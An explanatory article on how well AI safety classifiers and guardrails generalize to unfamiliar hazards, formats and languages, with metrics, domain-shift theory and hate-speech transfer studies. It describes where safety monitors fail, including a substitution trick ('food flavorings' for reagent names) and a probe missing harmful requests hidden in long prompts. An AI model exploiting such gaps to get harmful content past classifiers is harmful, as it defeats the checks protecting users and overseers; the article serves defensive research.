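# How far safety classifiers trained on one kind of hazard work on others

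## Safety classifiers and what it means for them to generalize

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is harmful under a written policy. Companies run these classifiers beside the main language model because that model's own training to refuse dangerous requests sometimes fails. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier flags a violation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or stop the reply altogether. It can also close the accounts of users who violate its policies.

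A hazard domain is a kind of harm that a classifier may have to catch, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks or fraud. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for a specific type of harm. Other developers publish general-purpose classifiers, known as guardrails, that each cover a list of harms. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. With both approaches, the training data leave out some hazards. Users may still send requests involving those hazards, so a classifier's value depends partly on how well it handles them.

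### Where classifiers sit and what form they take

An input classifier checks the user's request before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer. Blocking a request early avoids running the main model, while checking the answer catches cases where an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful result, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out. Some harm is visible only when the request and answer are read together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who got a model to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless by itself. Anthropic responded with an "exchange" classifier, which evaluates the answer alongside the request.

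Safety classifiers commonly take one of three forms: a fine-tuned model, a prompted language model or a probe.

Developers make a fine-tuned classifier by collecting examples, labelling each one harmful or harmless, and adjusting a model's weights until its outputs match the labels. Many of the examples are synthetic data, written by a language model, sometimes from a constitution (a policy that lists both forbidden and permitted content). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that a classifier traditionally trained this way is never given the policy itself. Training only moves the model towards some boundary that fits the labelled examples. Many boundaries may fit them equally well but classify a hazard that the examples don't cover differently, so it is hard to predict from a fine-tuned classifier's training score how it will behave on new hazards.

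A prompted language model takes the policy and the content together as input and returns a verdict, so developers can change the policy by editing text, without retraining the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, although OpenAI also fine-tuned it for the job. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it, and that it is slow and expensive to run. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) describes an intermediate approach, in which developers fine-tune one model on several classification tasks, each with its own prompt.

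A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability: p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Because the language model already computes the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

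Developers often combine these forms in stages. In the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a fine-tuned classifier. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content about biology or self-harm and then sends that content to a reasoning model. This saves a lot of computation, but if the first stage wrongly clears a request involving a new hazard, the request never reaches the second stage, even if the second stage would have caught it.

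### Counting a classifier's errors

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold, the score above which the system flags an item. Take an imaginary classifier that has processed 10,000 requests at one fixed threshold, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

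Four measures follow from the counts.

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 80/100, or 80%. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 20%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: 99/9,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 80/(80 + 99), or about 45%.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R into a single number, 2PR/(P + R), which comes to about 0.57. Many papers multiply it by 100.

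Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 98.8% here. A classifier that flagged nothing would score 99%. This is why Google, in its guide for developers, advises against using accuracy when one class is rare.

Precision has a related weakness, because it depends on how common harmful requests are. If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same but only 100 requests in a million are harmful, the classifier still catches 80 of them but also raises 9,999 false alarms. Precision drops below 1%, and F1 falls with it. Comparisons of F1 between test sets therefore need care. In the sets that Artificial Analysis used, about 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, while 200 of the 450 prompts in XSTest are unsafe. A classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate on both would get a much higher F1 on XSTest.

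Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and usually lowers recall too. Since nearly all real traffic is harmless, operators tend to choose a tolerable false-positive rate first and accept the resulting recall. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their main comparisons so that each classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

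The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless items are in the test. A hard negative is a harmless item that closely resembles a harmful one. For example, a question about how a famous data breach happened resembles a request for help carrying out a new one. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier for cyberattacks. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary harmless prompts and 14.09% of the hard negatives. A low false-positive rate on everyday chat is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can tell harmful intent from a risky-sounding subject.

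Another measure, AUC (the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate), needs no threshold. According to Google, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. AUC is convenient for comparing models, but it includes performance at thresholds that no operator would choose. For their strongest classifiers, Martin and Roger therefore add a variant that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

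The gap between AUC and recall matters especially for new hazards. A classifier may score every request about an unfamiliar hazard higher than harmless chat but lower than requests about the hazard it was trained on. Its AUC on the new hazard would then be excellent, but its recall at the existing threshold could be close to zero.

### Three meanings of generalization

Researchers use the word "generalization" for several different abilities, and a classifier can have one of them without the others.

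Hazard transfer means catching harm in a domain absent from the classifier's training data, while the underlying idea of harm stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on conversations about chemical weapons might flag a request for help with a phishing campaign. Both involve seeking help to hurt people, but they share almost no vocabulary or technical content. The flag is hazard transfer if the policy in force forbids all serious harm, but a false positive if the policy covers only chemical weapons. The natural way to measure hazard transfer is to leave some topics out of training and test on them afterwards, as *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) does.

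Policy transfer means applying a new written policy at the time of use, without retraining. OpenAI gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating in the game. Such posts break the forum's own rule but are harmless under any ordinary safety policy. Putting the rule in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it, according to *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail for text and images. Martin and Roger found two such failures in fine-tuned classifiers, which flagged harms that the stated policy does not cover (overflow) and kept applying the training policy after the prompt had changed it (sticking).

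*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this ability by pairing one image with two policies that call for opposite verdicts, and counting the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. A classifier that ignored the policy would give the same answer both times, so it would get exactly half of the individual questions right and none of the pairs.

The remaining meaning is that a classifier recognizes the same hazard in a new format or language. A request about breaking into a company's network might arrive as a one-line question in English, as the same question in Swahili, or as a sentence buried in an enormous codebase. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe they trained on short prompts missed 13.69% of short cyberattack requests and 99.13% of requests placed inside very long prompts. This probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a few harmful sentences barely change the average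 when hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code surround them. Long prompts were a coverage gap for this probe, meaning a kind of harmful request, or a way of delivering one, that a classifier mostly misses.

The gap came more from the probe's design and training than from the difficulty of the requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, missed 8.58% of the short attacks and 6.06% of the long ones. A more flexible probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 87.88% of the long attacks at first. After the researchers added long prompts to its training data, it missed 1.34%, at 22 times the training cost.

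A different change of format has a similar effect on guardrails. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 85.24 on one set of user prompts but 9.83 on a set of agent traces, the logs of an AI agent's steps and tool calls. The two sets contain different cases, so format alone may not explain the drop. But after they rewrote 1,000 existing safety cases as conversations and agent traces and fine-tuned the same model on them, its F1 on the agent traces rose to 66.40, so much of the failure seems to have been due to format.

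The evidence on languages is less uniform. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports that every family of guardrails it tested scored highest in English, and that English results overstate protection in other languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran an older multilingual test on 13 recent chat models and found that the rate of unsafe answers from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models differed by no more than one percentage point between widely used languages and those with little training text. That result is about chat models' own answers and does not carry over to separate classifiers, which are often much smaller.

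Several things can change at once in real deployments. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, built a test from the AI regulations of 13 jurisdictions, each in its original language. Both the language and the rules vary between parts, so a low score on one part could come from either. The distinction also matters for choosing a remedy. Adding long prompts to the training data helps with long prompts, but there is no reason to expect it to help with an unfamiliar weapon. Pham and colleagues make this distinction too, and do not claim that their guardrail is robust to entirely new safety domains.

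### Why developers care about hazard transfer

If classifiers transferred reliably between hazards, developers could train on the hazards with plentiful data and rely on the classifier for the rest. They have little choice but to do this for some hazards, because examples and qualified experts are scarce. Nuclear weapons are a clear case, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret. To build a nuclear classifier, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude for weaknesses, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on synthetic prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

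The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the 300 prompts were concerning and only about 80 were harmless. With no false alarms on 80 prompts, the true false-positive rate could still be 3 or 4%, which is far too high for general traffic. The classifier did raise false alarms on real conversations, including some about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic relied on a further step to clear them by reviewing flagged conversations together. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) observes that it can be hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb. Few people can write realistic examples of either, and it is not practical to repeat a year of expert work for every conceivable hazard.

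New hazards also appear after training ends. *LPG* (2026), which presents a guardrail that accepts written policies, argues that developers cannot list every constraint in advance and that constraints change faster than any retraining cycle. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guardrail that is retrained each time a new threat scenario appears. Each round trains a fresh model on all the data so far, and the new version goes into service only if its F1 reaches 95 on the new scenario and falls by no more than 5 points on any older one. This limits how long a known gap stays open, but retraining starts only once someone has identified the threat. Until then, users have whatever protection the classifier's earlier training provides.

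## What domain-shift theory says about a new hazard

Domain-shift theory is the branch of learning theory that studies classifiers whose training data differ from the data they are later used on. It gives guarantees about error on the new data and states when those guarantees hold. Theorists call the training data the source domain and the new data the target domain. If a developer trains a classifier on data about chemical weapons and then relies on it to catch requests about cyberattacks, the chemical weapons data are the source and the cyberattack requests are the target.

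In this theory, a domain consists of a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible input, and a labelling rule, which gives the correct verdict on each input. Either can change from one domain to another.

### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, only the inputs change, and the correct verdict on any given text stays the same. The agent traces on which guardrails do badly are an example, since a harmful request is still harmful inside a log of tool calls. Pham and colleagues found that such a change also makes a guardrail's confidence scores less reliable. Every public guardrail they tested had an expected calibration error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. This error is the average gap between the confidence a classifier reports and how often it is right, so a threshold chosen on familiar data may behave quite differently on new data.

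A new hazard is also a covariate shift if the policy forbids all serious harm. Under such a policy, a request for ransomware already counts as harmful, but the training data contain no such requests.

In other cases the labelling rule changes, so the same text needs a different label. A detailed question about how a toxin damages cells may be allowed on a service for professional biologists and forbidden on a general chatbot. A classifier can identify the question's content correctly and still mislabel it, because the text doesn't indicate which policy applies.

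The proportion of harmful content can also change between training and use. Half of a synthetic training set may be harmful, while nearly all real traffic is harmless, which lowers precision even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. The mix of harms can change too. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper on training chat models to refuse harmful requests, economic harm made up 3.4% of the training prompts and 7.6% of the evaluation prompts. Categories that each supplied under 5% of the training data made up 38.6% of the evaluation. After a standard form of training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of prompts in those rare categories and 16.5% of the others. The rare categories may also be harder, so scarcity may not explain the whole difference.

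### A bound on target error

The best-known guarantee comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the family of rules that training could produce, such as every linear probe on a given set of activations. For every rule h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

where error is the probability of a wrong verdict. Developers can measure the source error on labelled examples that they held back from training.

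The divergence d measures how much the two domains differ with respect to the rules in H. For any two rules in H, the inputs on which they disagree have some probability in the source and some probability in the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these probabilities over all pairs of rules. It is large when two rules agree almost everywhere on the training data and often disagree on the new data. Estimating it takes only unlabelled examples.

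The last term, λ, is the lowest combined source and target error that any single rule in H can achieve. If λ is large, no rule in H works well on both domains. For a probe, λ is small if the language model represents chemical harm and cyber harm similarly enough that one set of weights can detect both. Whether it does has to be tested experimentally. Measuring λ requires labelled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of it would not need to adapt a source classifier.

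The proof is short. Call the best joint rule h\*.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h\* plus the probability of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of d, the two rules disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that disagreement is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h\*.

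Adding these up gives the bound, and the two errors of h\* combine to make λ.

Estimating d from a finite sample adds another term, 4√((2D·log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m). Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and D is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family is. For a linear classifier, D is one more than the number of features. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews with 1,600 features and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews the extra term is nearly 10, although an error cannot exceed 1. They left the term out and compared the shape of the bound with the real errors, without treating the bound's value as an estimate.

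The bound also applies to the share of all verdicts that are wrong, while developers mostly care about recall on harmful requests. If a share π of target requests is harmful, missed harmful requests contribute π times the miss rate to the total error, so the miss rate is at most the bound divided by π. With a bound of 0.05, which would be very good, the classifier misses at most 10% of harmful requests on a test set that is half harmful, but it could miss all of them in traffic that is 1% harmful.

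### Putting in numbers

Computing the divergence exactly is intractable even for linear classifiers, so researchers use a proxy. They mix equal numbers of unlabelled source and target examples, train a classifier to tell which domain each came from, and measure its error rate, err. The proxy distance is 2(1 − 2·err), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right.

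Take a chemical-weapons classifier with a source error of 0.01. Requests about chemistry and about hacking use such different words that a domain-telling classifier might err only 2% of the time. The proxy distance is then 2(1 − 2×0.02) = 1.92, half of that is 0.96, and the bound comes to 0.97 plus λ. Tossing a coin gives an error of 0.5, so the bound promises nothing. Other error rates give the following values, with the source error still at 0.01:

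| Error of the domain-telling classifier | Proxy distance | Bound, before adding λ |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.92 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 45% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.01 |

A useful guarantee therefore requires the two domains to be almost indistinguishable. Two batches of chemistry questions from different months might meet that condition, but two different hazards are very unlikely to.

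The proxy tends to be smaller than the divergence in the theorem, for two reasons. Training rarely finds the classifier that best tells the domains apart, so the measured error is too high and the distance too low. The proxy also covers only the sets of inputs that a single rule flags, while the divergence covers the richer collection of sets on which any two rules disagree. A large proxy therefore shows that the true bound is at least as bad, provided the domain classifier belongs to H, but a small proxy doesn't guarantee that the divergence is small. If a developer used a large language model to measure distance for a linear probe, the proxy might exceed the true divergence, because the model could detect differences that no linear probe can.

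A vacuous bound does not predict failure, though. The divergence is set by the pair of rules that disagree most, and the trained classifier may have little in common with either of them. An experiment from 2006 illustrates this. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, took a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained it on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They tried three ways of turning words into features:

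| Features | Proxy distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Original word features | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random combinations of those features | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Features learned from words common to both domains | 0.211 | 0.216 |

With the original features, the two domains were nearly as far apart as the measure allows, yet the error was less than half what it was with random combinations of them. The random combinations had blurred the difference between nouns and verbs as well as the difference between financial and biomedical text.

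In the later experiment with Amazon reviews, Ben-David and colleagues used clothing reviews as the target. With book or DVD reviews as the source, the distance term alone was above ½, so the bound was useless as a guarantee. But the bound had roughly the same shape as the real error, and more distant sources gave higher errors. The distance may therefore help a developer rank possible training sets even when the bound is too loose to guarantee how well any of them will work.

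Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightens the bound with a divergence that counts only disagreements between the trained classifier and another rule. A different training objective also removes the source-error term, leaving only λ, the new divergence and a small remainder. For a new hazard the source-error term was only 0.01 out of 0.97, so removing it changes little. The tighter divergence may help more, but λ remains, and Stavropoulos notes that it is unavoidable in the worst case.

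### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a classifier can detect only whether a request is about chemistry and whether its intent is harmful. A developer trains it on harmful and harmless chemistry requests. The rule "intent" flags every request with harmful intent, while the rule "topic and intent" flags only those that are also about chemistry. Since every training example is about chemistry, the two rules give identical results on all of them, and both have a source error of zero.

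On cyber requests, "intent" has a recall of 1 and "topic and intent" has a recall of 0.

Suppose H contains just these two rules and half of the cyber requests are harmful. The rules never disagree on the source and disagree on half of the target, so d is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The best joint rule is "intent", which makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ is 0. The bound on target error is therefore 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 for both rules. The actual target error is 0.5 for "topic and intent" and 0 for "intent". No bound on the whole family could be tighter, but this one is the same for the good rule and the bad one. Stavropoulos's version of the divergence also gives 0.5 for both.

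Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that happens to predict the labels in training but is not what the developer meant. Topic is a tempting shortcut, because a few technical words give it away, whereas intent often depends on the whole request. Which shortcuts remain open depends on what else is in the training data:

| Training data | "Topic" alone | "Intent" | "Topic and intent" |
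|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chemistry, harmless everyday chat | fits | fits | fits |
| The same, plus harmless chemistry | ruled out | fits | fits |
| The same, plus other harms labelled harmless | ruled out | ruled out | fits |
| The same, plus other harms labelled harmful | ruled out | fits | ruled out |
| *Recall on cyber harm* | *0* | *1* | *0* |

(The last two rows of training data are alternatives, each added to the row with harmless chemistry.) Harmless everyday chat can't separate "intent" from "topic and intent", however much of it a developer adds, because both rules classify it as harmless. Hard negatives from chemistry rule out "topic" alone, but they don't separate the other two rules either. Only harmful requests on other subjects can do that, and which rule they favour depends entirely on how the developer labels them. Labelling them harmless makes sense for a company that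 wants a separate classifier for each hazard, but it trains the classifier to ignore other harms. Labelling them harmful pushes the classifier towards "intent".

A classifier that scores requests can fail in the same way as a rule that requires both topic and intent. Suppose it gives one point for a chemical topic and one for harmful intent, and flags anything above 1.5. Harmful chemistry requests score 2, harmful cyber requests and harmless chemistry requests both score 1, and harmless cyber requests score 0. The classifier ranks cyber requests perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but its recall on them is zero because none score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the harmful cyber requests would also flag every harmless chemistry request.

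Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) state the general point formally in *Rural Readiness*. Their motivating case is a diagnostic tool trained at large research hospitals (the source) and then used in remote areas (the target). The source data eliminate every rule that does badly on them. Without some assumption linking the source to the target, the data give no reason to prefer one remaining rule over another. Training still picks one, and the pretrained model and the training algorithm both influence the choice, but this kind of theory does not predict which rule that will be.

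### What unlabelled examples cannot settle

Collecting real cyber requests without labelling them would save a developer money, but it may not be enough to choose between the rules. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied this setting, where a learner gets labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples and may use any algorithm. They considered three assumptions: that the divergence is small, that λ is small, and that the labelling rule is the same in both domains. The first two together are sufficient for adaptation to succeed, but an unchanged labelling rule cannot replace either of them.

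One of their examples uses closely spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the source and are all harmless, while the even-numbered points are the target and are all harmful. (The original uses the labels 0 and 1 instead of harmless and harmful.) H contains the rules that flag everything below some cut-off. The same labelling rule applies to both sets, and they are so evenly interleaved that the divergence is tiny. The best rule for the source flags almost nothing, so it misses nearly the whole target.

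The general proof constructs two labellings of the target that both fit all the learner's data. Any classifier's errors under the two labellings add up to 1, so for any algorithm, there is a labelling under which its error is at least ½ with probability at least ½.

The relevant case for a new hazard is a large divergence with a small λ, as in the two-feature example. If the policy forbids all serious harm, a classifier that uses only intent makes no errors on chemical or cyber requests. If the policy covers only chemical weapons, a classifier that uses both topic and intent makes no errors on either. So λ is zero and the unlabelled cyber requests are the same under either policy. The written policy would settle which classifier is correct, but a conventionally trained classifier is never given it.

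A common remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target. The same authors built two tasks that give the learner identical data. Reweighting cuts the target error from 1 to nearly 0 in one task but raises it from 0 to nearly 1 in the other.

These are worst cases built from artificial examples. Ben-David and colleagues wrote in the 2006 paper that they did not expect such examples in realistic problems with a sufficiently rich family of rules, because the true labelling rule is usually about equally simple in both domains. But it is hard to derive guarantees from realistic assumptions. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* showed that even under very strong assumptions, including that some rule in a small family fits the target perfectly, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.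 It also identified settings in which unlabelled target examples provably help and can replace most of the labelled ones.

### Making two domains look alike

Another approach is to shrink the divergence by learning features that have the same distribution in both domains. In the toy example, the method would ideally discard the topic and keep the intent. But it has no labels for cyber requests, so it could equally well match harmful chemistry requests with harmless cyber requests, and vice versa. The features would then have the same distribution in both domains, but the classifier would be wrong about every cyber request.

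Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a numerical example. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies both domains perfectly. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the domains. Both are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence d is zero. But the upper half is now positive in the source and the lower half is positive in the target, so any rule is wrong about each point in exactly one domain. The source and target errors therefore always add up to 1, and λ has risen from 0 to 1.

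A further problem arises when harm is more common in one domain than in the other. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier built on them flags the same share of each. Suppose that half of the source examples are harmful but only 1% of the target requests are. A classifier that makes no errors on the source then flags half of the target requests, so at least 49% of its verdicts on the target are wrong. Zhao and colleagues prove an inequality that also applies when the feature distributions match only partly. It is weaker in this case, requiring only that the source and target error rates add up to at least 0.14.

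A similar pattern appeared in experiments with three sets of digit images, in which some digits were more common in one set than in another. Accuracy on the target rose during the first ten or so iterations of alignment training and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept improving. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that forcing the domains together can also throw away information the classifier needs on the target.

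### Training on several hazards

Training data covering several hazards might separate "intent" from "topic and intent", even if data on one hazard cannot. Adding positive examples of fraud to the training data rules out "chemical topic and harmful intent", but the classifier could still learn "chemical or fraud topic, and harmful intent", which has zero recall on cyber harm. Each additional hazard rules out some of these topic lists and leaves others.

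Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, worked out how many domains a learner must train on to generalize to new ones. They assume that the domains are drawn at random from some population, and that at least one rule in the family the learner chooses from has reasonably low error on all of them. After training on n domains, the learned rule fails on a share of new domains that is at most about G/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. G, the domain shattering dimension, is the size of the largest set of domains such that, however the set is split into two groups, some rule in the family does well on one group and badly on the other.

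List-like rules make G as large as it can be. For any list of hazards, the family contains a rule that catches harmful requests on the list and misses all the others, so G equals the total number of hazards. The theory then gives no useful guarantee until the developer has trained on almost all of them. If the family could express only "intent", the developer would need no training hazards. The value of each extra hazard therefore depends on how easily the classifier can memorize a list of topics, and large neural networks can do that very easily. A tendency to prefer the simpler rule might still help them work on new hazards, but this theory does not cover that tendency.

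The same paper explains why developers should look at each hazard separately. One rule might have an error of 0.3 in every domain, while another has an error of 0 in half of the domains and 0.5 in the rest. Ordinary training on the pooled data selects the second rule because its average error is 0.25, although it is no better than guessing in half of the domains. The learner that Dwork and colleagues analyse instead picks the rule with the smallest worst-case error across the training domains. The advantage of such methods is less clear in practice. *Rural Readiness* cites experiments in which carefully tuned pooled training was highly competitive with them on standard benchmarks.

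The assumption of random draws is also a poor fit for safety, because attackers look for the hazards that a classifier misses and new technologies do not arrive at random. *Rural Readiness* drops the assumption and lets an adversary choose both the training domains and the target. The learner is then guaranteed only to do about as well on the target as the worst rule that the training domains did not eliminate. For a classifier trained only on chemistry, that rule is "topic and intent", so the guaranteed recall is zero. Many near-identical training domains are no better than one, because they all eliminate the same rules. Chemical-weapons conversations from ten different language models, for example, would teach a classifier little about fraud.

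Another result in that paper applies to hazards for which experts can label only a few examples. For the hardest families of rules, a small labelled sample from the target does not, in the worst case, reduce the amount of source data required until the sample is large enough to train on by itself. The two-feature example has only two rules, so a single labelled cyber request with harmful intent is enough to choose between them.

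Theory can guarantee more about new domains when it assumes more about how domains are related. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) finds that learning to handle new domains can be impossible when they may differ in any way, but possible with enough training domains when they share some structure. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for domains that have an explicit order, such as from short inputs to long ones. A guarantee about longer inputs covers only length, so a classifier proved to work on prompts of any length could still fail on prompts about an unfamiliar weapon.

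### Classifiers that may decline to answer

Recent theory also considers learners that can abstain. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) describes testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner compares labelled training data with unlabelled target data, then either rejects the target altogether or returns a classifier with a proof that its target error is nearly as low as possible. In a related model, PQ learning, the learner rejects individual inputs. It may reject only a small share of inputs like those in its training data, and it must rarely misclassify the target inputs it accepts.

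A classifier that can decline to judge unfamiliar requests suits a staged safety system, where it could send them to a larger model. The two-feature classifier trained on chemistry and harmless everyday chat has seen every combination except harmful intent without a chemical topic, so it would decline to judge only those requests. These include harmful cyber requests, which it would send on instead of clearing. Real requests have far more than two features, however, and many harmless ones are unfamiliar too. The guarantees don't limit how many target inputs the classifier declines to judge, so an operator could end up sending much of its traffic to the larger, more expensive model.

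Computation is another obstacle. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that an efficient method for rejecting whole test sets can be converted into one for rejecting single inputs, when neither method assumes anything about the training distribution. Rejecting single inputs was already known to be computationally hard, so rejecting whole test sets must be hard too, even for linear classifiers. Efficient methods exist when the training data follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve, and for linear classifiers when the learner can request the correct label of any example within the range covered by the training data.

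## Hate-speech classifiers tested on other targets and other platforms

Content moderation has the longest record of transfer tests. Researchers were building classifiers for hate speech and other abuse well before they were used for chatbots, and have often trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another. Hate speech usually means abuse aimed at a protected group, such as a religious or ethnic one, or at a person for belonging to it. Testing a classifier on a new target group is similar to testing it on a new hazard, because it has to recognize the same kind of harm in unfamiliar subject matter. A new platform is more like a change of format, although the definition of abuse often changes too.

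Most of these tests date from before 2025 and used models far smaller than today's. Their scores are out of date, but the causes of failure that researchers identified may still apply.

### Classifiers that learned the topic

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared six datasets of abusive posts. Abuse is too rare on social media for a random sample to contain much of it, so every dataset's creators had to look for more. Some began with random posts and added others that were likely to be abusive, such as posts by users whom moderators had blocked. Others searched for words or pages that tend to attract abuse, so the search largely determined the topics.

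Wiegand and colleagues trained the same simple text classifier, fastText, on each dataset. They measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for abusive and harmless posts.

| Training dataset | Sampling | Score on the same dataset | Scores on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | random, with additions | 88.2 | 60.3 to 85.8 |
| Founta (Twitter) | random, with additions | 87.3 | 61.3 to 84.7 |
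| Razavi (mixed) | random, with additions | 83.3 | 60.2 to 73.3 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | by topic | 80.5 | 53.0 to 61.7 |
| Warner (mixed) | by topic | 71.8 | 49.3 to 61.8 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | by topic | 70.4 | 55.7 to 69.3 |

The average score fell from about 80 on the dataset a classifier was trained on to 63 on the others. For comparison, a classifier that flagged nothing would score about 47 on the Kaggle data.

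The Waseem dataset was the one researchers used most. Its search terms had brought in many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, so words like "football" and "announcer" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues tested a classifier trained on this dataset with 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them, but at most 5% were abusive, so its false-positive rate was at least 68%. When they removed 25 such topic words from the dataset, the score on the dataset fell from 80.5 to 74.7. A classifier could also do well by recognizing three people's writing, because two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones.

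Sampling probably doesn't fully explain the differences in the table. The datasets that transferred best also had more explicit abuse, and a swear word is evidence of abuse on any platform. But the football example shows how a good test score can come from the dataset creators' choice of topic. Developers who write prompts for synthetic training data also choose topics, so they could introduce the same problem.

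### What predicted transfer between datasets

In *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize across datasets?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) looked more systematically for predictors of transfer. They standardized the labels of nine English datasets and trained 1,698 classifiers of four types, including fastText and BERT, a small language model from 2018. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict each classifier's performance from features of the model and the data.

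A classifier had to do well on its own dataset to do well elsewhere, although the Waseem results show that this is not enough. The training and test categories also mattered. Data labelled "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" made better training sets for other datasets than data labelled "hate speech", perhaps because those categories are broader. The share of unfamiliar words in the test data also predicted transfer. A developer can measure this share without labels, as with the divergence in the domain-shift bound, and it is likely to be high for a new hazard. These are correlations, however, and a random forest can't show that any one feature causes good transfer.

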